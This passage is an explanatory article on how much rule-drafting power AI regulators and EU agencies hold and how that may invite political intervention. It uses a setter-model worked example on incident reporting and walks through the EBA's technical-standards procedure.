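# Agenda-setting powers of AI regulators and their day-to-day independence

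## What are agenda-setting power and day-to-day independence?

A legislature that creates a public body for artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how far that body may go in making rules. It can limit the body to giving advice. It can also let the body draft rules that a minister or commission must then accept, reject or send back, or let it adopt binding rules on its own authority. Political scientists treat this as a question of agenda-setting power, which covers who may put a proposal to the decision-makers and how free they are to change it. They treat a body's independence, its freedom from political direction, as a separate matter. The two may conflict, because a government that can no longer rewrite a regulator's drafts has a reason to care how the regulator writes them, and could end up interfering more in its daily work. Whether governments behave this way, and whether they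 would do so with AI, is an open question.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without the power to impose binding rules on companies. A frontier-model regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Both kinds of body are new, and most of the relevant research concerns older ones, especially European Union agencies.

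Font (2018), in *Informal Rules and Institutional Balances on the Boards of EU Agencies*, follows the political scientist Daniel Kelemen in defining an EU agency as an EU-level public authority that has its own legal personality and some control over its organisation and money, and that EU legislation creates for clearly specified tasks. Rittberger, Ruffing and colleagues (2024), in *The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, counted 38 such agencies and sorted them by task. Some, such as the European Banking Authority, help to prepare rules. Others also apply rules case by case. The European Medicines Agency, for example, prepares the decision on whether a medicine may go on sale. A third group, which includes the border agency Frontex, helps to carry out policy on the ground, and a fourth only gathers and publishes information. The European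 Commission, the EU's executive, proposes most EU laws and decides whether to adopt the detailed rules that some of the agencies draft.

### Three grades of power

A hypothetical rule can show how the three grades of power differ. Suppose an AI body wants every developer of advanced models to report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them.

An informal agenda-setter gives advice or opinions that the deciding authority may change or ignore. If the AI body publishes an opinion in favour of a 72-hour deadline, the minister may adopt it, replace it with a week, or do nothing. The body may still persuade the minister. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, describes informal agenda-setting as the work of a "policy entrepreneur", who defines a problem and offers a solution on which the decision-makers can agree. Drawing on John Kingdon's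 research on American politics, he says the entrepreneur needs a reputation as an expert or leader, political connections or negotiating skill, and the persistence to wait for the right moment. Informal agenda-setting works best when the decision-makers are unsure what the problem is or what they want done about it, so the body is less likely to persuade a minister who has already settled on a one-week deadline.

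A formal agenda-setter is a body whose draft rule the deciding authority must accept, reject or send back, and can hardly rewrite. When the AI body has this power and submits a draft with the 72-hour deadline, the minister cannot change the number herself. She might prefer a week but think a 72-hour duty better than none. If sending the draft back would get her nothing better, she accepts it, and the body's figure becomes law although the body has no power to adopt rules itself. If she thought a 72-hour duty worse than none, she would reject the draft, and the body would have to propose a deadline closer to the one she wants. The body's power is therefore limited to drafts that the deciding authority prefers to having no rule.

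Pollack defines a formal agenda-setter as an actor that can place before legislators proposals they can adopt more easily than amend, so the right to propose is not enough by itself. His example is the Council, where the EU's national governments vote on laws. Under two procedures used in the 1990s, "cooperation" and "consultation", the Commission had the same right to propose, and governments needed unanimity to amend its proposals. Under cooperation, they could pass a proposal by a qualified majority, which is larger than a simple majority. This gave the Commission considerable power, because it only had to find a text that such a majority would accept. Under consultation, passing a proposal also took unanimity, so any one government could block it, and Pollack rates the Commission's agenda-setting power there as minimal or non-existent.

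Ruffing, in *European Agencies Independence and Influence in Comparison*, describes some EU agencies as formal agenda-setters because the Commission has little room to deviate from their recommendations and must send back any proposal it finds unsatisfactory. One product of such an arrangement is the regulatory technical standard, a binding EU financial rule that a supervisory agency drafts and the Commission adopts. Busuioc (2013), in *Rule-making by the European financial supervisory authorities*, calls this kind of responsibility "(quasi-)rule-making", and the "quasi" is apt because the agency cannot make the rule law itself.

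Full rule-making power is the power to adopt binding rules without another body's approval. The AI body adopts the 72-hour rule itself, and companies must comply even if the minister objects. Pollack cites American regulatory agencies as bodies that adopt regulations. According to Pollack, politicians hand over such authority because the rules may be too complex for them to debate in detail, or because the rules may need the credibility of a regulator with no incentive to be lenient with particular firms. A legislature can still pass a new law that overrides the rule or takes the power away.

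A body can have different levels of agenda-setting power over different subjects. For example, an AI regulator might adopt its own inspection procedures, submit drafts on incident reporting, and only advise on export policy. Asking whether a body has agenda-setting power therefore makes little sense without specifying the subject.

### Independence on paper and in practice

A body's political principal is the government, legislature or commission that gives it its powers and can change them. The term comes from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party hands a task to another whose aims may differ. A body may have several principals. Ruffing and Weinrich, in *Mapping the European administrative space*, name three for EU agencies: the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament. The Commission thus sets the agenda for the Council and Parliament when it proposes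 laws, but is a principal when an agency submits a draft.

Formal independence is the protection from political direction that a body's founding law provides. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, trace the idea to research on central banks and describe how Gilardi adapted it to other regulators. He examined provisions in the founding laws such as the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal, who may overturn the body's decisions and where its budget comes from.

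Day-to-day independence, which scholars usually call de facto independence, is a body's freedom in practice to form its own views and make decisions without political direction. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, a body must both form its own preferences and be able to act on them. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) clarifies the first requirement by defining independence as the degree to which an agency takes day-to-day decisions without interference from politicians, meaning inducements or threats, and without considering what politicians would prefer. On this definition, a regulator who drafts what she guesses the minister wants has lost some independence, even if she received no instruction.

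Gilardi and Maggetti also ask how free a regulator is from the firms it regulates. That is a serious question for AI, but it is separate from independence from ministers, since a regulator could be wholly free of ministers and still defer to the companies.

A regulator can be more or less independent in practice than the law suggests. Hanretty and Koop observe that drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers over public bodies, though nobody expects ministers to use those powers regularly, so someone reading only the statute would underestimate how free these bodies are. Elsewhere, politicians may habitually ignore the protections in the law, leaving a body less independent than its statute implies.

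Independence in practice is much harder to measure than independence in law, so Hanretty and Koop use two substitutes based on the careers of agency heads. The first is the percentage of changes of government followed within six months by a change of agency head. If the head of a country's AI regulator leaves soon after three of five changes of government, the score is 60 per cent. The second is turnover, which is one divided by the average number of years that heads stay in office, so an average stay of five years gives 0.2. These numbers are easy to collect and compare, but they are crude, because a head may leave for her own reasons or stay for a decade by doing what ministers want.

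Scholars also disagree about whether a body's powers should count as part of its independence. Wonka and Rittberger (2009), in *How Independent are EU Agencies?*, define formal independence as the powers that principals delegate minus the controls they keep. On this definition, an AI body that gains the right to draft binding rules becomes more independent even before anyone looks at how ministers respond. Hanretty and Koop treat powers as a separate feature. Ruffing and Weinrich agree, and they revised the earlier European index because a single item on whether an agency takes binding decisions had made up 25 per cent of the score. The separation is essential here because we can't test whether a power reduces a body's independence if the measure of independence already includes that power.

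### Protecting the work and protecting the people

Formal independence has two parts, and a legislature can grant either without the other. Decision-making independence is a body's legal freedom to set its own priorities and procedures, manage its staff and make its own decisions. Decision-maker independence is the legal protection of the people who run the body, through rules on their appointment, term and removal. An AI regulator with decision-making independence could spend the year on incident reporting even if the ministry wanted it to work on something else. If its head also had decision-maker independence, the minister could not dismiss her over that choice.

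Rittberger and colleagues illustrate the difference with two EU agencies that have the same overall level of formal independence. The European Medicines Agency is largely free to decide its internal processes and priorities, but its political principals control its personnel fairly tightly. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre's personnel have considerable protection, but its principals tightly control its decisions. Small procedural differences also affect independence. The European food safety agency chooses its own network of academic experts, whereas the medicines agency must work with experts nominated by national authorities.

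Ruffing and Weinrich score these protections only as they are written in law, rating each provision from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most independent. A board member's term earns a 1 only if it is longer than six years, well beyond the term of any Commissioner or member of the European Parliament. They then average the ratings within each of five categories and average the five results. Three categories concern decision-making and two concern decision-makers, so freedom over the work counts slightly more than protection of the people who do it.

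### Independence and influence

Influence is the extent to which a body's proposals end up in the adopted rules. It is easy to confuse with independence because an ignored regulator and an obedient one can both look weak. Invented cases about the incident-reporting rule illustrate each combination of influence and independence.

- High independence, high influence: the body's staff study past incidents and settle on 72 hours without any word from the ministry. The minister adopts their draft unchanged.
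- High independence, low influence: the staff do the same work and reach the same figure, but the minister sets the deadline at 30 days.
- Low independence, high influence: while the staff are still drafting, a ministry official tells them that the minister will return anything shorter than a week. They submit a draft with a one-week deadline, and the minister signs it.
- Low independence, low influence: the ministry tells the staff to recommend a week. They do so, companies complain, and the minister drops the subject.

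Ruffing argues that formal agenda-setters among the EU agencies tend towards the third case, in which they have great influence but in exchange face intervention in their daily decisions. The case also exposes a weakness in the idea of influence. Anyone who compared the draft with the final rule would find a perfect match and conclude that the body had succeeded completely, even though the deadline came from the ministry. A high rate of adoption shows that the body's text became law, but the judgement in that text may be someone else's.

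### Signs of political intervention

Political intervention is any attempt, open or private, by a political principal to shape a body's decisions, staff, budget or mission. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since a minister who answers to voters may have good reasons to intervene.

Principals can act before an agency starts work or afterwards. Wonka and Rittberger count the choice of a congenial head among the early controls. They add that a principal who learns of a decision while the agency is still preparing it may intervene before the agency takes it. Pollack lists later controls, which include power over budgets and appointments, legislation that overrides the agency, and revision of its mandate. Ruffing and Weinrich call abolition the hardest sanction. An observer of an AI body could look for six signs of intervention, none of which proves it alone.

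| Sign | What it might look like | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials attend drafting meetings | Ministry staff join the working group on incident reporting and comment on the text | The drafters wanted legal advice |
| Informal veto | The staff drop the 72-hour option after a private warning that it will fail | The objection was a good one |
| Partisan appointment | A new government replaces the head with a party ally | The old head's term had ended and the new one is well qualified |
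| Budget cut | Funding falls in the year after an unwelcome draft | The government is cutting spending everywhere |
| Changed mission | A minister moves staff from testing models to promoting the industry | The legislature has set new priorities |
| Rejected draft | The minister refuses the 72-hour rule or sends it back | The draft contained a legal error |

Rejected drafts need the most careful interpretation. A principal who rejects a draft is intervening openly, and often lawfully. But a lack of rejections is poor evidence of independence, because the minister may have liked every draft, or her officials may have settled each one with the regulator's staff beforehand.

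Private warnings and pressure in drafting meetings usually leave no public record, unlike appointments, budgets and formal rejections, so researchers have to ask the people who were there. Font conducted 60 anonymous interviews to learn how the boards of EU agencies work in practice. The Commission usually has only one or two seats on these boards, alongside a member for each EU country. But one of its representatives described sitting in "a kind of triumvirate with the director and the chairperson", an arrangement that appears in no agency's founding law.

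## Why would the power to propose rules attract political intervention?

A minister who can rewrite a regulator's draft can wait for the text and change what she dislikes. If the regulator is a formal agenda-setter, she has to get what she wants before the text arrives. The case for expecting more intervention builds on this difference, in four steps:

1. A draft that the politician can hardly amend moves the final rule towards what the regulator wants.
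2. Where the two disagree, the politician loses by this.
3. Influencing the draft while the staff are writing it costs her less than rejecting it afterwards.
4. She therefore intervenes at the drafting stage, which is part of the regulator's daily work.

Economic theory supports the claims about where the rule ends up and who loses. The claim about costs is an assumption about how governments work, and the conclusion depends on it.

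### The setter model

The theory comes from local politics. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies referendums in which a public bureau proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. The bureau, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as it can. Nobody else can propose an alternative, so voters must choose between the bureau's budget and the fallback, which is whatever applies if the proposal fails. The bureau therefore asks for the largest budget that at least half the voters prefer to the fallback.

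A worse fallback therefore makes the setter stronger. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. They also proposed a test in Oregon, where a school district had to hold a vote if its budget exceeded a legal limit based on its 1916 spending. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a low limit would spend more than districts with a high one, because voters in the low-limit districts faced the threat of schools with little or no money.

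The same reasoning, with some adaptation, applies to a politician and a regulator. Every possible rule on incident reporting can be placed on a scale of strictness from 0 (no duty at all) to 100. In this example, the existing rule is at 20, the politician's ideal is 50 and the regulator's is 75. Both judge a rule by its distance from their own ideal, so a rule at 60 is 10 points worse for the politician than one at 50.

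If she can amend the draft freely, she changes whatever number arrives to 50, and the regulator gains nothing by proposing.

Suppose instead that the politician can only accept or reject the regulator's draft. Rejection leaves the rule at 20, which is 30 points from her ideal, so she accepts anything up to 80. The regulator proposes 75, and she accepts. She ends up 25 points worse off than if she could amend the draft freely, but rejecting it would have left her 30 points worse off.

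Many real arrangements lie between these extremes, because a politician may be able to override a draft only with effort, such as winning a fight in parliament or finding experts to write a rival text. If she would accept a rule up to 10 points stricter than 50 to avoid that effort, she overrides only drafts above 60, so the regulator proposes 60.

Suppose her officials can also press for 50 in meetings and phone calls while the staff are still drafting, which would lose her 12 points in total. This is worthwhile if she can only accept or reject the proposal, because she would otherwise lose 25. It isn't worthwhile if she can override the regulator for 10 points, because she would then lose only those 10 by leaving it alone during drafting. If she can amend the proposal freely, she has no loss to avoid.

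To generalize the example, let *q* be the existing rule, *p* the politician's ideal, *r* the regulator's ideal, *k* the cost of overriding and *s* the cost of steering, with *q* < *p* < *r*.

Loss without steering = the smallest of (*r* − *p*), (*p* − *q*) and *k*

The politician gains from steering only if *s* is smaller than this loss. That requires the politician to disagree with the regulator by more than *s*, dislike the existing rule by more than *s*, and need more points to override than to steer. A little agenda-setting power therefore need not attract intervention. The regulator that the politician can override for 10 points moves the rule from 50 to 60, and the politician still has no reason to interfere with its staff.

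### How much the existing rule matters

The value of the power to propose rules changes sharply with the rule already in force. In the table, the ideals stay at 50 and 75, and the politician can only accept or reject a proposal.

| Existing rule | Strictest draft the politician accepts | Rule adopted | Politician's loss | Saving from steering at a cost of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 5 | None |
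| 35 | 65 | 65 | 15 | 3 |
| 20 | 80 | 75 | 25 | 13 |
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 13 |

If the existing rule is at 45, the power to propose is worth only 5 points to the regulator, so steering the regulator would be a waste of a politician's effort. If the existing rule is below 25, the regulator already gets its ideal rule, so it would gain nothing more from an even weaker existing rule.

By contrast, a politician whose ideal is 20, the same as the existing rule, simply rejects anything stricter. Romer and Rosenthal reach the same result for budgets: once the fallback is at or above the middle voter's ideal, the setter cannot get a larger budget through. The result assumes that rejection carries no penalty. After a serious accident, a minister who refuses a safety rule might face a political penalty equivalent to 15 points. She would then accept a draft of up to 35. Keeping the subject off the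 regulator's work programme would be worth 12 points to her, and the sign of her intervention would be the absence of a draft.

Romer and Rosenthal did not study a field with few rules, so what follows is an inference from their model. Suppose an AI body gains the power to draft rules on a subject that no binding rule covers. A politician who wants some regulation would be left with none if she rejected the draft, so she would accept one much stricter than she likes and has good reason to shape it early. A politician who wants no regulation can reject the draft and leave the staff alone. A shortage of rules therefore makes intervention more likely only where politicians want some regulation or find it embarrassing to refuse. Politicians who want regulation may also lose more by waiting for another draft as time passes, if AI models become more capable while an old rule stays the same.

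Romer and Rosenthal discuss proposals to make American agencies justify their whole budgets from zero every few years. They argue that such reviews might strengthen an agency whose work legislators value, because legislators would approve a generous budget rather than get nothing. A fallback above zero would restrain the agency better. A legislature could likewise write a moderate default rule into an AI body's founding law, to apply whenever a draft fails. With a default at 45, the regulator in the example could get no more than 55, and the politician would have little reason to interfere.

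### Is early influence really cheaper?

Romer and Rosenthal's model has no drafting stage. They observe only that people who lose from an agenda setter's monopoly would gain by spending resources to weaken it, and that organising to do so may itself take a lot of resources. Officials could weaken the monopoly by steering a draft, but the regulator would have to go along with it, and a regulator that can get an outcome of 75 has little reason to settle for 50 because an official asks.

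The minister could threaten to reject anything above 50. If she and the regulator dealt with each other only once, she would be bluffing, because she prefers 75 to the existing 20. The threat becomes more believable if they deal with each other every year, since she could reject one draft to show that she means it and get milder ones afterwards. Romer and Rosenthal exclude this possibility by modelling a single vote. They also assume that the setter knows exactly what the voters want. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

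If the minister can't credibly threaten a veto, he or she needs another way to influence the regulator, such as through its budget, its mandate or its leaders' jobs. Formal independence removes some of these options and makes steering harder. If strong legal protection raised the burden of intervening from 12 points to 30, the minister would accept a rule at 75. A legislature that grants drafting power together with strong protection therefore gives politicians more reason to intervene but also makes intervention harder. We can't tell from the model which effect is larger. We can't tell from the statute alone either, because, as Gilardi and Maggetti point out, formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

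Early influence probably often takes little effort and carries little political risk, because the staff have not yet committed themselves to a text and a private comment spares the minister a public refusal that she would have to explain. But she may not know in advance which drafts she will dislike. Suppose she loses 12 points by following each draft, and would lose 25 points on one draft in three if she followed none. By following them all, she would give up 12 points per draft to avoid an average loss of about 8, so she would do better to leave the regulator alone and accept an occasional bad rule.

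The minister can reduce the effort of oversight by relying on others to monitor the regulator. *The Politics of 'Eurocratic' Structure and the New European Agencies* (Kelemen, 2002) uses two terms from American research on how politicians oversee agencies. In "police patrol" monitoring, politicians check the agency's work themselves, while in "fire alarm" monitoring they rely on outsiders to report trouble. An AI company that disliked an early draft could alert the minister, who would need to step in only then. Intervening would take her less effort, but her attention would be drawn to the drafts that trouble companies most.

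### The tension between competence and control

Politicians also have to consider how intervention affects the quality of the draft. Competence-control theory, which Rittberger and colleagues take from Abbott and colleagues (2020), concerns governments that act through other bodies. A government wants a competent body, but competence gives the body leverage, because it can provide or withhold results that the government needs. Tight control reduces that leverage but also weakens the competence. Staff who expect their superiors to decide have little reason to build expertise, and Rittberger and colleagues expect them to wait for signals or orders before they act. In the worked example, the politician may get her rule at 50 but find it badly designed.

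The theory thus gives politicians reasons both to intervene and to hold back. Rittberger and colleagues think the choice is less sharp than Abbott and colleagues suggest, because a legislature can trade decision-making independence against decision-maker independence. They expected EU agencies that help prepare rules to receive a lot of both kinds, because such agencies need expertise and because a general rule spreads its costs over a whole group of products, whereas a decision on a single medicine may greatly affect one producer. In the founding laws, these agencies did have the highest average scores for both kinds of independence.

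EU lawmakers have evidently not responded to rule-drafting by writing unusually tight controls into the law. They may be content with the drafts, or they may rely on informal controls that no founding law mentions, which the four-step argument would lead us to expect. Rittberger and colleagues measured the law rather than behaviour, so their scores fit both explanations. Rules for the most capable AI models may also differ from the general rules these researchers have in mind. Few companies develop such models, so the costs would fall on a small group that can easily identify the rule's author and complain to ministers. By the researchers' reasoning, politicians would then have more cause to keep control, though this too is an inference.

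### Less formal control, more reason to appoint allies

Choosing a regulator's head may be the easiest way for politicians to influence it. Research on delegation has long used the "ally principle", by which politicians give more freedom to bodies whose preferences resemble their own. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) reverses this principle, arguing that politicians have more reason to put an ally in charge when a body already has a lot of freedom. A shared political outlook then partly replaces the orders that ministers can no longer give.

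The setter model shows why a minister could find it attractive to appoint a regulator's head with views close to their own. If the minister appoints a head whose ideal is 55 instead of 75, the regulator proposes 55 without any pressure, and the minister's loss falls from 25 points to 5. One appointment affects every draft during the head's term, whereas officials who press for changes have to start again with each text. An outside observer would see nobody instructing the regulator, and its drafts would pass easily.

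Accountability also gives ministers a reason to intervene. Ennser-Jedenastik notes that voters often hold politicians responsible for public services even when managers at arm's length run them. A minister may therefore take the blame for a regulator she doesn't control. If she expects companies to make the rules more lenient, she may want the regulator's head to be stricter than she is.

Ennser-Jedenastik applies the reversed principle to formal independence and reports that appointments to West European regulators fit it. Extending the principle to drafting power is a further step, but a reasonable one, because a minister who cannot amend a draft has also lost formal control. Ennser-Jedenastik also considers other motives for partisan appointments. Agencies may be easier than ministries to fill with party loyalists, and the public may pay less attention to them. But he cites Kopecký, Mair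 and Spirova (2012), who compared 15 European democracies and found that parties now use such appointments mainly to control state bodies and no longer mainly to reward supporters.

### Why politicians might stay away

All of this assumes that a politician who intervenes gives up only effort and some quality. She may also lose the benefit she wanted from creating an independent regulator. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that politicians delegate mainly to make their promises believable. A government can promise fair rules today, but it can't bind the next one, and it may be tempted to break the promise itself. His main example is public utilities. An electricity company can't move a power station after building it, so politicians may be tempted to win votes by forcing prices below the company's long-run costs. Companies foresee this and invest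 too little. An independent regulator reassures them, but only if politicians leave it alone.

In the model, lost credibility adds to the politician's losses from steering the regulator. If interference would frighten investors and lose her another 15 points, the total rises from 12 to 27, which is more than the 25 she would lose by accepting the regulator's rule. She therefore leaves the regulator alone.

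Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, tested whether governments give regulators more independence where credibility matters most. He scored the formal independence of 33 regulators in five sectors of seven European countries. Britain's telecommunications regulator, for example, scored 0.74 and its food agency 0.41. Regulators in sectors that governments had recently opened to competition tended to score higher, as the credibility argument predicts. Regulators also tended to be more independent in countries with fewer veto players (actors who must agree to a policy change), where a new government could more easily reverse its predecessor's promises.

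In a later comparison, however, Gilardi (2007) found that veto players and uncertainty about re-election affect delegation to central banks and to other regulators in opposite ways, which he calls a puzzle for current explanations. Franchino (2002) studied delegation to the Commission in 601 provisions of EU legislation. He found, to his surprise, that lawmakers generally attached more legal constraints when they delegated for credibility than when they delegated for efficiency.

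A more serious difficulty is that investors can react only to interference they find out about. A politician who steers a regulator privately may keep most of the benefit of its independence and much of the control. Ennser-Jedenastik thinks that some politicians may see high formal independence combined with informal control as the best arrangement available. Majone himself concedes that European governments accept independence in principle but often interfere in practice, out of political expediency and old habits of running industries directly. He mentions the first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority, who resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed him not to impose strict discharge limits on a textile firm near the minister's constituency. Concern for credibility may therefore do more to keep intervention private than to prevent it. Credibility might also matter less for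 some AI rules than for electricity prices, since a duty to report incidents puts little of a company's investment at risk.

Politicians may also lack the knowledge to intervene well. In the model, the minister can tell a draft at 60 from one at 75. She may be unable to do this if the draft covers test methods for advanced AI, and then she cannot know whether steering is worth 12 points or which changes to ask for. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole similarly argue that a boss in a company who knows less than a subordinate may do best to follow the subordinate's advice. But Majone warns against overstating the importance of expertise. Elected politicians design very detailed tax laws, and ministries and parliamentary committees can hire specialists. Politicians' time is harder to replace. Kelemen expects the Commission to give up routine technical work willingly so that it can concentrate on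 making and enforcing policy, and to resist most when it would lose powers it already uses. Politicians with limited time would probably ignore most drafts and intervene heavily in a few.

A politician may often have little reason to intervene because she and the regulator want similar rules. If the regulator's ideal is 52 and hers is 50, the power to propose can move the outcome at most 2 points from her ideal. This may be common when a regulator is new, because the ordinary ally principle suggests that legislatures give the most freedom to bodies they agree with. But an election can end that agreement. A government with an ideal of 70 might create a regulator with an ideal of 75, knowing the outcome would be at most 5 points from its own ideal. For a successor with an ideal of 50, the same regulator could produce an outcome up to 25 points away. Kelemen calls the danger that later governments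 will redirect an agency "political drift", and explains that legislators who fear it may give up some of their own control to protect the agency from their opponents. Disagreement can also cause trouble when an agency has no power over rules. Rittberger and colleagues mention that in the early years of the European Environment Agency, which collects and publishes information, its leaders quarrelled with the responsible Commission department over the agency's direction, which complicated its work.

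A regulator may answer to several principals who want different things. Suppose that a second authority with an ideal of 30 must also accept the draft. With the existing rule at 20, it accepts nothing above 40, so the regulator proposes 40. The politician with an ideal of 50 gains nothing by pushing for a higher number, because the second authority would reject it. The second authority would prefer a milder text, but it loses only 10 points at 40 and would have to give up 12 to change the draft, so neither intervenes.

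Rivalry between political institutions doesn't always protect a regulator. Kelemen expects the EU's national governments to favour close supervision by their own representatives, and the European Parliament to prefer open procedures that let outside groups report problems. An agency that must satisfy both may face two kinds of oversight. Rivals can also settle their differences in the founding law. When the EU created six regulatory agencies between 1990 and 1994, the Commission wanted to expand the EU's capacity to regulate. National governments agreed to the agencies but limited their powers and insisted that government appointees control them.

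## How do European agencies start binding rules?

EU agencies draft rules that another body adopts, for legal as well as political reasons. The EU treaties give the European Commission the job of filling in the details of EU laws, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limits how much discretion EU institutions may delegate to other bodies. Legislators therefore usually let an agency write the draft and leave the Commission to make it binding.

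### Legal limits on agencies

The limits go back to the *Meroni* judgment of 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a levy scheme for scrap metal. An Italian steel company challenged its bill and won. The Court ruled that the High Authority could pass on clearly defined executive powers, but not wide freedom to make policy. Lawyers took a later judgment, *Romano* (1981), to mean that agencies could not adopt general rules at all. *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (European Law Blog, 2014) gives two reasons for this case law: broad delegation could upset the balance of power among the EU's institutions, and the courts might be unable to review what the new bodies did.

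The Treaty of Lisbon, in force since 2009, made the Commission's role more explicit, but its articles on delegated and implementing acts do not mention agencies. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the European Parliament and the Council can authorise the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a law. Article 291 covers implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for carrying out a law. Under an EU law on AI incidents, a delegated act might fix a 72-hour reporting deadline and an implementing act might prescribe the form that companies fill in.

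The United Kingdom, then an EU member, tested these limits in a case about short selling (selling shares one does not own in the hope that their price will fall). A 2012 regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict or ban the practice in an emergency. The UK argued that this gave ESMA wide political discretion and that the treaty allowed legislators to delegate such powers only to the Commission.

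The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments in its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). The judges relied on the conditions attached to ESMA's power, which it could use only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. ESMA also had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system as a whole, notify the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months. The judges also held that agencies may adopt acts of general application, because the treaty provides for courts to review such acts.

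Agencies can therefore hold some binding powers, but the judgment does not establish how much power legislators could give them. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* criticises the judgment as brief and says the judges did not fully engage with the arguments of the Advocate General, who advises the Court. A permanent power to decide how much risk AI developers may take would involve far more discretion than a power to ban short selling temporarily, so the judgment gives little assurance that an EU agency could hold such a power. The EU AI Office avoids this problem because it is part of the Commission.

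### One standard, step by step

ESMA is one of three European supervisory authorities, along with the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). Article 10 of each authority's founding regulation sets out the procedure for regulatory technical standards. The version described here is the EBA's, from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010), as it stood on 31 December 2025. Legislators last changed Article 10 in 2019, and an amendment of October 2025 did not change it. *Tasks and powers of the Authority* (2020), an extract from EIOPA's founding regulation, has the same deadlines.

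The EBA's standards on payment cards went through every step. A 2015 law required card schemes, which run a card brand and set its rules, to be independent of the companies that process the payments. The law gave the EBA a mandate to specify what independence meant for accounting, organisation and decision-making. The EBA cannot start a technical standard without such a mandate, even if it thinks one would be useful. Under Article 10, a standard must also be technical and must "not imply strategic decisions or policy choices". When the European Parliament examined the original plans, the member responsible for its legal affairs committee's opinion wanted changes because some technical standards would involve policy choices.

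The agency must then hold a public consultation, estimate costs and benefits, and ask a group of industry and consumer representatives for advice. It may skip the consultation and the estimate only if they would be highly disproportionate to the standard's effect or urgency. The EBA consulted on the card standards for three months.

Next, the heads of the national banking supervisors vote on the technical standard as members of the agency's Board of Supervisors. The board's chairperson has no vote. Approval requires a qualified majority, which means at least 55 per cent of the countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. It also requires a simple majority of the members present from countries inside the EU's joint system of banking supervision, and a separate simple majority of those present from countries outside it.

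A Commission representative attends the board without a vote. The representative must leave when the board discusses an individual bank but can stay when it discusses draft standards. Article 42 forbids EU institutions and governments from trying to influence the members in their work, but it does not specify when a comment from the representative counts as an attempt to do so.

After the vote, the agency sends its draft to the Commission, with copies to the Parliament and the Council. The Commission has three months to decide whether to adopt it. If the Commission wants to refuse or change the draft, it must send the text back with written reasons, and the agency then has six weeks to amend the draft and resubmit it as a formal opinion. If the agency sends nothing, or sends a text that departs from the Commission's amendments, the Commission may adopt the standard with the changes it considers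 relevant, or reject it.

Finally, the Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one stops the standard. Until the 2019 revision, this period was one month if the Commission had adopted the agency's draft unchanged, according to Better Regulation's *Amendment of Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2014). The old rule gave the Commission a small reason not to change drafts, since an unchanged standard could take effect sooner.

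| Step | Time limit in the current text | What happened to the card standards |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | No fixed length | 8 December 2015 to 8 March 2016 |
| Submission to the Commission | Set in the law that contains the mandate | 26 July 2016 |
| Commission's decision | Three months | Letter with amendments on 5 January 2017, after more than five months |
| Agency's response | Six weeks | 16 February 2017, exactly six weeks later |
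| Final adoption after a response | No fixed limit | 4 October 2017, as Delegated Regulation 2018/72 |
| Objection by the Parliament or Council | Three months, extendable by three | None, and the standards took effect in 2018 |

The EBA took exactly the six weeks it was allowed, and the Commission missed its three-month deadline by more than two months. Under Article 10, a draft does not automatically become law when the Commission is late. Since 2019, the Commission has had to tell the Parliament and the Council if it will miss the deadline, but Article 10 sets no penalty for missing it.

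### How hard is it to rewrite a draft?

The Commission can change an agency's text. Article 10 allows amendments "where the Union's interests so require", which is a loose test, and the Commission needs only "prior coordination" with the agency, not its consent. An agency that refuses the changes can delay them by six weeks but cannot block them.

In the setter model's terms, the Commission can override the agency, but doing so takes effort. Its officials have to draft replacement wording on a technical subject and defend it in a letter that the Parliament and the Council will see. Either institution may then invite the Commissioner and the agency's chairperson to a meeting to explain their differences. This is probably too much trouble for a dispute over a reporting form, but a letter and a six-week wait are minor compared with a rule that could cost an industry billions of euros.

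The agency's position is stronger if the Commission follows recital 23 of the founding regulation. A recital is part of a law's preamble and guides its interpretation, but is not binding. The EBA (2017), in its reply on payment cards, took recital 23 to mean that legislators intended the Commission to amend drafts that broke EU law, were disproportionate or went against the basic principles of the single market in financial services. On this reading, the Commission should check a draft for defects but not change its policy. The article itself does not list these grounds, so the agencies' claim to be formal agenda-setters depends partly on the Commission's restraint.

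An agency can't gain much by refusing to write a draft. If it misses its deadline, the Commission can set a new one, and if the agency misses that too, the Commission may write the standard itself. The Commission must then consult the public and give the agency six weeks to propose changes, which roughly reverses their usual roles.

The Commission also has considerable influence over when a rule appears. In October 2025 it reviewed outstanding mandates for detailed financial rules, including technical standards. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission deprioritises non essential level 2 acts* (2025), it concluded that measures under 115 of these mandates could bring high compliance costs and complexity, and postponed its deadline for adopting those measures to 1 October 2027. Where a law required it to act sooner, it planned to propose removing the requirement. Even if an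 agency has an excellent draft on one of these subjects, it may have no way to get it adopted.

### Law or preference? Four disputes

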